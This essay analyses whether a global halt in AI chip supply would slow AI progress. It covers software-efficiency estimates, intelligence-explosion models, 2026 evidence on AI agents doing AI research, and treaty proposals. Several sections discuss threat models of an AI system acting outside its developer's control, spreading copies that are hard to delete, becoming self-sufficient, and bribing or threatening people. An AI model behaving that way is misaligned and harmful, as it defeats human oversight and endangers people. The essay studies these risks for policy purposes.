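Researchers measure software progress by picking a fixed result, such as a test score, and comparing how much computation the methods of different years need to reach it. If a new method needs a tenth of the computation, training has become ten times as efficient. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses the loss of OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 as an example. Loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text. Better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

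Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, got a lower figure from their own experiments. They trained small models using different combinations of public training recipes and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes 3.7 times. If the two gains multiply, the total is 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. Their largest runs used only 10¹⁹ FLOP, which one H100 can do in a few hours, and the experiments couldn't include methods that companies keep secret.

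Both estimates cover only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that loss doesn't capture gains from the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks such as solving science problems and writing code. Those gains can be large. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Software as a whole has therefore probably improved faster than the estimated 1.9- to 2.5-fold a year.

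Even if software efficiency grew only 2.5-fold a year, it would be about 16 times today's level (2.5³) three years into a halt. The 35 million H100e still running could then do as much useful training as 550 million could with today's methods.

### The dispute over AI systems doing AI research

AI systems already do part of the work of AI research. If they could do all of it, each software improvement would produce AI systems that are better at research or need less computing power, and these would find the next improvement sooner. A very fast version of this loop on unchanged hardware is called a software-only intelligence explosion.

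Tom Davidson and colleagues at Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of very advanced AI, consider such an explosion likely enough to plan for. In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden estimated that once AI systems could fully automate AI research, there would be about a 60% chance that they would make more than three years of normal progress in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that they would make more than ten years of progress in that time.

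The main objection is that AI researchers have to test their ideas by training models, which takes chips. If a company gained a million excellent researchers but no new hardware, most of them would have to wait to use the existing chips. Those who expect fast progress reply that good researchers waste fewer experiments, and that they can often test an idea on a small model and predict how it will work on a large one.

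Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show how much of this disagreement depends on one number, the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power, written σ (sigma). It measures how easily one can stand in for the other. If salaries rise by 1% relative to the price of computing, a company that keeps its costs as low as possible will raise its ratio of computing to staff by σ per cent. When σ is above 1, extra labour can largely make up for missing chips. When it is below 1, research runs into a ceiling that only more chips can raise. The formula is:

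*research effort = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))*

K is the computing power available for research, L is the amount of research labour (human or AI), and γ (gamma) is the weight given to computing. When σ is 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ).

Suppose K and L both start at 1 and have equal weight. AI systems then multiply L by 100 while K stays fixed, as it might under a halt.

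| σ | Research effort with 100 times the labour | Most that any amount of labour could achieve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.89 | 7 | about 300 |
| 1 | 10 | No limit |
| 2.58 | 35 | No limit |

The same hundredfold increase in labour makes research effort 35 times as large at the highest value of σ and has no effect at the lowest. But a σ slightly below 1 would still allow very fast progress for some time, because research effort could grow a great deal before reaching its limit.

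More research effort leads to runaway progress only if new ideas don't become too hard to find. Whitfill and Wu write the speed of software improvement as:

*speed of improvement = θ × A^φ × (research effort)^λ*

A is the current quality of the software and θ (theta) is a constant. The exponent φ (phi) determines whether past discoveries make the next ones easier or harder. The exponent λ (lambda) is below 1 if researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's work. Whitfill and Wu assume that AI systems can fully replace human researchers and that better software lets the same chips run more of them. Under these assumptions, progress runs away if σ is above 1 and φ + λ is more than 1. If σ is below 1, progress runs away only if φ alone is more than 1. With φ at 0.4 and λ at 0.8, progress would run away in the first case and fade in the second. Whitfill and Wu find a φ above 1 fairly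 implausible, because it would mean that a constant number of human researchers could make progress run away without any AI help.

### What the estimates of σ are worth

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected data on wages, staff numbers, computing prices and training computation for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. As computing became cheaper relative to staff, the companies used much more of it per employee, which gave an estimate of 2.58.

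The second version of the estimate assumes that useful experiments must grow with the largest models. It replaces computing power with the number of near-full-size training runs a company can carry out, and σ comes out at about zero. If that is right, no number of AI researchers could speed up progress on fixed hardware.

Neither estimate is reliable. Calculating computing prices a different way reduces the first from 2.58 to 0.89. For the second, Whitfill and Wu lacked better data, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. The number of near-full-size experiments therefore never changes in their data, and they warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong.

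The two versions differ mainly over whether small experiments are good enough. Some direct evidence comes from Magic, an AI company that says it must rely on efficient algorithms because it doesn't have 100,000 chips. Magic trained a series of models at tenfold steps from 10²¹ to 10²⁴ FLOP. It reports in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that it matched the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about a fiftieth of the computation, for around $500,000. The saving was 45-fold on research papers and 127-fold on mathematics. This shows that a company with few chips can find large savings that still hold when it scales up a thousandfold. But Magic's largest run was about 500 times smaller than Grok 4's, and the result covers pretraining only.

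The history of software progress also supports the sceptics. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues tested past improvements individually and found that most saved little computation at small scale. Most of the historical gain they could explain came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose advantage over older designs grows with the amount of computation. Small experiments would have greatly understated its value. Some of what researchers count as software progress therefore depended on having more chips, and that part would end with a halt. Patel and Han's modest 3.7-fold gain from better recipes fits this account, since their small models couldn't have shown improvements that help only at large scale.

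Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, instead ask how much a better model speeds up the search for the next one. They call progress self-sustaining if it accelerates with no growth in human labour or training compute, which is close to what a halt would require. They calculate that each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Engineers' reports of how much AI helps them imply about 9%. At that rate, a model ten points better makes research about 2.4 times as productive, rather than the four times needed. Progress on fixed hardware would then continue but gradually slow. However, the 9% is a rough estimate, and Cunningham and colleagues see ample evidence that it has been rising.

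People, as well as chips, could limit AI progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models how better software makes AI researchers cheaper to run and reduces the share of research tasks that only humans can do. If even a few tasks still required people, each further drop in the cost of AI labour would help less. By design, the model leaves out shortages of computing power for training and experiments, so it describes the best case for progress during a halt.

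### Evidence from 2026

All of this year's main evidence comes from companies that were rapidly adding computing power. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year through 2025. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, triple its 2025 spending. Anthropic's spending on computing reportedly rose from about $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $6 billion in the second.

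OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss for 13 models, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that developers should use loss as a shared measure of progress and base safety standards on it. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

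AI help with research may explain part of the change, but there is a simpler explanation. In *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem, applied the accumulated research all at once and trained with much more computing power. The loss record fits this quite well. It shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart (Don't Worry About the Vase, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026). The philosopher Toby Ord has also suggested that the sudden change may be a measurement artefact.

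Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a METR research note from 5 December that tries to explain why two broader capability indexes stayed on trend while loss fell faster than its trend. The faster fall in loss is therefore weak evidence that capability is growing faster, and even weaker evidence that it would do so without new chips.

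OpenAI's figures on its own research agents are more directly about AI doing AI research. *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reports that between March and October 2026, the share of delegated tasks that agents completed unaided rose from 23% to 46% for work that would take a person two to four hours. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Researchers may have got better at choosing which tasks to delegate, so the agents' own improvement could be smaller. The agents' abilities were also uneven: *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs models.

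These agents needed much more computing power as well as better software. Their total running time rose elevenfold, to 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. Under a halt, OpenAI would have to take the chips for such an increase from its customers or its experiments. People also still supplied many of the ideas. Researchers credited humans with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce important pretraining insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. In September, OpenAI had warned in *Research acceleration* (2026) that research has many possible bottlenecks and that overall progress probably won't keep up with measures such as the number of experiments.

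METR tried to measure the overall effect in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It had access to internal information, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The Rundown AI reports that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), and that METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the increase.

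In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist disputes that AI assistance explains why Anthropic's progress doubled in speed. OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length and agents were too weak to help much with research. Anthropic's progress may have sped up later for the same reason. Its computing power was also growing fast, so AI assistance, reasoning training and added computing power are at least three explanations that fit the data. Of these, only AI assistance would clearly keep speeding up progress if the supply of new chips halted.

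Epoch AI considered slower growth in computing power in its May 2026 analysis and saw no reason to expect progress to stop. It gave three reasons: steady spending would keep adding chips for years, the chips would keep getting better, and companies could research and train new models on a fixed amount of computing power. A supply halt would leave only the third. Epoch AI didn't estimate how fast progress would be in that case.

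### One, two and five years after a halt

A rough projection can combine software progress with the slow loss of chips. In an ordinary year before the halt, computing power grew about 2.5-fold and software improved about 2.5-fold, so the two together multiplied useful computing by 6.25. Progress under a halt can then be expressed in ordinary years:

*ordinary years of progress = ln (total gain under the halt) ÷ ln 6.25*

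For example, if software keeps improving 2.5-fold a year while 6% of chips fail, useful computing grows 2.35-fold in the first year, which is 0.47 of an ordinary year's growth. The table starts after owners install the last chips.

| Software progress after the halt | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slows: 1.9-fold in the first year, then half the previous year's rate | 0.3 years | 0.5 years | 0.5 years |
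| Holds steady at 2.5-fold a year | 0.5 years | 0.9 years | 2.3 years |
| AI research triples the pace | 1.5 years | 2.9 years | 7.3 years |

The first row shows what the sceptics might expect if research badly needs more experiments. By the fifth year, software would be improving so slowly that chip failures would cancel out the gains, although existing models would still work as well as before. The tripled pace in the last row is slightly above the top of METR's range for Anthropic. Davidson and Houlden's explosion would be faster than any of these, with more than three ordinary years of progress in the first year. In all three rows, a doubling of software efficiency counts as much as a doubling of chips, which Gundlach and colleagues' results make doubtful over long periods.

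In the first year, the leading developers would probably do better than the first two rows suggest, because they could rent or buy chips from other users and draw on research they hadn't yet put into a large model. OpenAI may have had such a backlog before 2026. By the second year, developers would have used up much of their backlog and the largest training runs would be growing more slowly, so any shortage of experiments would become noticeable.

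The projections differ so much after five years that they are of little use as forecasts. If people still did most of the research, the most likely result would be between the first two rows, because developers had more chips every year when they achieved the recent 2.5-fold pace. If AI systems could do nearly all of the research and σ was close to 1 or higher, the last row could be too low. For a halt in late 2026, the 9% estimate supports the slower outcomes, but a year of models like those of 2026 could raise it above 15%.

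## At what stage a supply halt would matter

Nobody has tried a worldwide halt in the supply of AI chips, so analysts judge when one would matter by imagining a plausible sequence of events and working out what a halt would change at each point. Much of this work comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every mental task. Its researchers have worked out the details of a halt more fully than almost anyone else, but they also advocate one.

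*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) draws the dividing line at the training of the first catastrophically dangerous model. Barnett, who works at MIRI, defines this as a model that could cause large-scale harm, could substantially help to develop one that could, or could be modified to do either. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, so before anyone trains a dangerous one, governments need to control only the clusters large enough to do it. Afterwards they have to control every machine that could run the model, and a handful of GPUs is enough for that.

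A halt would also have different effects once AI systems did much of the AI research, once a system acted outside its developer's control, and once AI systems could make their own hardware. These stages can overlap, and people may not notice when one begins. Barnett warns that nobody can identify a "point of no return" in advance, because researchers can't tell what a system will be able to do before they train it. AI had arguably begun to do much of the research by October 2026, judging by OpenAI's agents.

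### Before anyone trains a dangerous model

At this stage a halt denies developers the chips they need for larger training runs. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) call this a "Chip Production Moratorium" in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*. They argue that if the hardware needed for dangerous AI does not exist yet, a moratorium could delay such AI by decades, perhaps even without controls on existing chips. They add that its effectiveness depends on how soon governments enact it. The stock of chips sold has more than doubled since they wrote in July 2025.

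A supply halt would take some time to have an effect. Chips already in the pipeline would keep the stock of running chips growing for up to about seven months, and training runs would take about six months to outgrow the largest current site.

From then on, the delay depends on how much more computing the first dangerous model needs and on how fast software improves. In an ordinary year, new chips and better software together multiply useful computing by about 6.25. Under a halt, software progress of 2.5-fold a year and chip losses of 6% multiply it by 2.35. If the model needs N times as much useful computing as developers have when the last chips arrive, then:

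*delay in years = ln N ÷ ln 2.35 − ln N ÷ ln 6.25*

The last column of the table repeats the calculation for a world in which AI systems have already tripled the pace of software progress.

| Extra computing the model needs | Delay at the ordinary pace of software progress | Delay at triple the pace |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.4 years | 3 months |
| 100 times | 2.9 years | 5 months |
| 1,000 times | 4.3 years | 8 months |

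None of these delays is close to "decades". A delay that long would require software progress to depend heavily on new chips. If progress slowed as quickly as some sceptics expect, software gains on fixed hardware would never exceed about 3.6-fold, and even a model that needed ten times as much computing could not be built. If software progress depends less on new chips, governments would also have to restrict research to cause a delay of decades. Barnett and colleagues call such restrictions helpful but perhaps unnecessary.

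The number of new chips available right after a pause would depend on the stage at which governments had halted supply. Some people object that a pause would only lead to a later jump, because developers would come out of it with years of new methods to try on a large supply of new chips. At the pace of late 2026, factories make about 36 million H100e a year. If they had stopped making accelerators and then went back to that pace, they would need about a year to double a stock of 35 million, which is slower than the stock was growing before. But if governments had only blocked installation while production continued, more than 100 million H100e would be in storage after three years, and owners could quadruple the running stock as fast as they could find power for it.

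The jump in software is harder to prevent. Developers would immediately use most improvements on the chips they had, but they would have to save any that help only in very large training runs for later. A government strong enough to impose a halt could at least lift it slowly. *AI 2040*, a plan Daniel Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and colleagues published in July 2026, aims for gradual progress. Larsen said development should take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

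Another objection is that a halt would speed up rival chip industries. China's experience under American controls partly supports this, but Huawei still produces far less computing power than Nvidia, and it has relied on foreign dies and memory to produce that much. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, estimates that copying the whole supply chain would probably take even an advanced country more than a decade. Rival industries would therefore be a small problem during a halt of two or three years, but a serious one if the halt lasted fifteen.

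MIRI replies that a halt doesn't need every country to join, because a coalition that controlled the advanced chips, the fabs and access to cloud computing could deter or detect work elsewhere. That is plausible if the coalition includes China. If it doesn't, China would have the strongest reason of any country to build its own supply chain, and it would already have fabs.

### While AI systems do much of the AI research

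Once AI systems do much of the research, a supply halt would deprive companies of the new chips they need to run more AI researchers and test their ideas. Companies would notice within months, because their AI researchers' use of computing power has been rising so fast. They could offset part of the loss by moving chips from serving customers to research, renting chips from other owners, or improving their software so that the same chips could run more AI researchers.

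The table above shows that a halt would delay progress much less at this stage, because new chips would account for a smaller share of the growth in useful computing. Their share is half in an ordinary year, but only a quarter if software progress triples (growth is measured in logarithms, so that a doubling always counts the same). The calculation assumes that AI researchers could keep up the triple pace without extra chips for experiments. If they couldn't, the delay would be longer than the last column indicates. The estimates of how well research labour can replace computing power are too poor to settle whether they could.

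Davidson and Houlden think it more likely than not that full automation of AI research would set off a burst of progress. If it did, much of that burst could be over in the roughly seven months before a halt at the fab began to have an effect.

This is why Barnett counts a model that can automate AI research as catastrophically dangerous even if it could do no direct harm. Limits on training wouldn't contain it, since it could speed up the search for better algorithms just by running, and rules for human researchers wouldn't contain it either. Barnett also thinks companies will find such models especially tempting, because the danger is less obvious than with a model that could, for example, help make a weapon.

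### After a system acts outside its developer's control

A supply halt would leave such a system with the machines it already uses, but without new chips for training a larger successor. If 6% of chips failed each year, the existing stock would take about 11 years to halve, and even at 20% it would take three years.

Losses on that scale would hardly matter to a system that only needed to keep running. If 99% of the chips sold by September 2026 disappeared, the rest could still run hundreds of thousands of copies of it. Barnett notes that the files of the best openly released models take up only about a terabyte, so storage is no obstacle either.

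People would instead need to find and stop the copies. Barnett calls verifiably deleting a model an unsolved problem. Ordinary training spreads copies of a model over many chips and saves many intermediate versions, so a developer that had deleted everything might be unable to prove it. Barnett also cites a study by the think tank RAND on far more drastic steps, such as trying to shut down the global internet, and doubts that even these would be certain to work.

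A halt would still have some value here. Training a successor takes a large cluster, and large clusters are few enough for people to guard. Guarding them would be easier if no new ones were being built. But a halt would deny new chips to everyone, including those who wanted more computing power to look for the system or protect other computers from it.

### When AI systems can make and maintain their own hardware

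Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, proposed a test for this last stage in early 2026. An AI population is self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. It would need robots to maintain power plants and data centres, and eventually to mine quartz, make silicon wafers and print chips on them. Better software would fit more copies on the same chips for a while, but Cotra expects those gains to run out, after which the population could grow only by adding hardware.

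The test for self-sufficiency depends on what people have handed over to AI systems as well as on what those systems can do. If people still run all the power plants, the AI population isn't self-sufficient, even if AI could run them. Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and is more likely than not to exist within ten. In an interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, she described how this could happen. In the early 2030s, AI would probably surpass the best human experts at any job that can be done remotely on a computer. Within perhaps another year or two, it could be operating enough machinery to run chip factories, repair them and gather the raw materials.

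Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI and robotics, thinks this is much too fast. In a debate with Cotra, published in the magazine Asterisk as *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, he gave less than a 10% chance that it would happen within 20 years and a 10 to 20% chance that it never would. His median estimate was 50 years.

Lee's main argument is that physical machines spread slowly even when they work. Six years earlier, he had watched small delivery robots carry lunches around a university and concluded that they would soon be everywhere. The company behind them has grown a lot since then, but the robots are still not everywhere. A humanoid robot would also have to be cheap and easy to repair. A prototype that runs for two hours on a battery and breaks after a few days cannot replace a human body that can work for decades. Even with a good prototype, Lee expects that building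 the hundred million or more robots required would take 10 to 20 years.

They also disagreed about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee thought that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs, because thousands of people in Taiwan each know how to keep a particular machine working. Cotra answered that companies will train AI systems on this knowledge, since chip production can't keep up with demand and automating it would be profitable. More capable systems could also work out unfamiliar tasks by trial and error, as people do.

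Lee has the better argument on logistics. A modern economy needs people in many places, such as a mine in Chile or a crawl space with a broken cable. Even if robots did 99% of each job, somebody would still have to be there to do the rest. Other sceptics point to electricity. Power grids would probably fail within days or weeks without people to maintain them, and chips and robots would then stop working. An AI system that brought down human society too early would therefore cut off its own supplies.

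Replacing today's supply chains with simpler and slower ones would take years, and the builders would need power and parts in the meantime. AI systems in no hurry may eventually be able to get by with such chains, as is usually argued, because people built today's to be cheap. Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people, and Lee agreed, but neither has data on how automated the chain already is. Cotra would like somebody to map it and track how the number of people falls, because a system that needed only a few thousand could get by with bribing or threatening them.

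The disagreement matters for a halt because the answer determines whether the chips would outlast AI's dependence on people. The table starts from the 42 million H100e sold by September 2026 and assumes nobody makes any more.

| Time until AI is self-sufficient | Left at 6% a year | Left at 20% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years (Cotra: more likely than not by then) | 23 million | 5 million |
| 20 years (the earliest Lee finds plausible) | 12 million | 0.5 million |
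| 50 years (Lee's median) | 2 million | 600 |

No one has run an accelerator for 20 years, so the figures in the lower rows are probably too high. If Cotra is right, much of the stock would still be working when AI systems no longer needed human industry, but if Lee is right, most of it would have worn out by then. Both forecasts assume that chips keep arriving. A halt would probably push either date back, because it would slow the growth of AI in general and idle fabs would give AI systems less chance to learn to run them.

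Once AI systems were self-sufficient, a supply halt would not deprive them of any chips, because they would be making the chips themselves and there would be no seller for governments to stop.

### How strong a lever is a halt?

The best argument for a halt is that most of the stock is new. More than 60% of the computing power sold by September 2026 was less than a year old. At the current growth rate, a halt that month would have prevented even larger additions over the following year.

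A supply halt would need fewer inspectors than any data-centre measure that could prevent as much. Barnett and colleagues point out that only a few dozen advanced fabs matter, that satellite images and electricity use can show whether they are running, and that rival states can check this without trusting each other. They think one government might even impose the moratorium alone as a last resort. AI also still depends on people for fabs, spare parts and power, and while it does, a halt gains time in which people can still take stronger action.

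The first argument against a supply halt is that it would leave existing chips running. Even on cautious assumptions, those chips could already run tens of millions of copies of a large model, and chip failures would take many years to change that. The prospect of a halt could also make the stock larger. Barnett expects that states that saw a ban coming might stockpile chips to hide some from inspectors. Even if nobody bought more than usual, the stock would keep growing while governments negotiated.

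Timing may be the most serious weakness of a supply halt. Barnett and colleagues also describe a plan called "Last-minute Wake-up", for a world whose leaders take no substantial steps until AI is very advanced and has already done great harm. Governments have often treated other risks this way. If they treat AI the same way, they will impose a halt when AI systems are already doing the research or acting outside anyone's control, which is when it would achieve least. An early halt would achieve far more, but leaders would have to accept its downsides before seeing the harm it was meant to prevent.

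### Pairing a halt with control of existing chips

A supply halt alone would leave existing chips available to anyone who can get access to them, so most detailed proposals add some control over those chips. The most complete proposal is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The United States and China would lead the treaty. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) states its premise that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. Many AI researchers put the risk much lower, and the treaty's terms look extreme without that premise.

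Scher and colleagues consider the objection that tracking down old chips is pointless because new ones will soon outnumber them. They answer that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the total. For example, indictments and investigative reports point to nearly 300,000 H100e smuggled into China by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). That is less than 1% of all the computing power sold by September 2026, but if the chips were all in one place, they could repeat the training run of Grok 4 in about four weeks. Under a supply halt the objection fails, because no new chips would arrive to outnumber the old ones.

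The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a five-hundredth of the compute used to train Grok 4, and require approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Within 120 days, each country would have to move every cluster larger than 16 H100 equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into sites that inspectors monitor. Large data centres could stay in place under their current owners. Smaller owners might have to move their chips and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

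Scher and colleagues chose 16 chips because that many would need about a week to reach the lower training limit and two years to reach the upper one. A cluster of 100,000 H100s could pass the upper limit in about four hours, so a treaty that ignored existing clusters could hardly enforce any limit on training.

Under the draft, factories could keep making accelerators if inspectors could follow each one from the fab to a monitored site. Production would have to stop only where that wasn't possible. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a milder system of licences and production quotas that governments could adjust as stockpiles changed. But even a quota of zero would limit only new chips and leave today's stock in place.

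One clause would make the stock shrink faster by barring owners from salvaging parts from broken chips without permission. In an ordinary halt, owners would depend on broken machines for spares. The clause would also count broken chips as working until inspectors certified their destruction.

Finding the chips would be the hard part. Scher and colleagues think that governments could easily find a site with 100,000 chips and could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. Inspectors would also need to visit in person, because on-chip monitoring that could resist a government's tampering is probably two to five years away. Barnett judges that tracking new production is considerably easier than tracing chips already sold, which is a reason to start keeping records before any halt, while sellers still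 know where their chips went.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge a risk in leaving the chips in existence: a country that abandoned the treaty could start a large training run almost at once. If governments had scrapped the chips and the fabs, that country might need a decade or more to build what it needed, which would give others time to intervene. Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using existing AI. Scrapping them would also make any cluster that a country managed to hide far more valuable, because everyone else would have destroyed theirs.

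The draft is designed for a world where nobody has yet trained a catastrophically dangerous model. If somebody had, inspectors would need to check what each chip was running, including chips in clusters too small for the draft to cover. Barnett thinks this may be prohibitively difficult. As a last resort, states could power off their AI chips and let inspectors from rival countries confirm it. This would also end the ordinary uses of AI that could continue under a supply halt.
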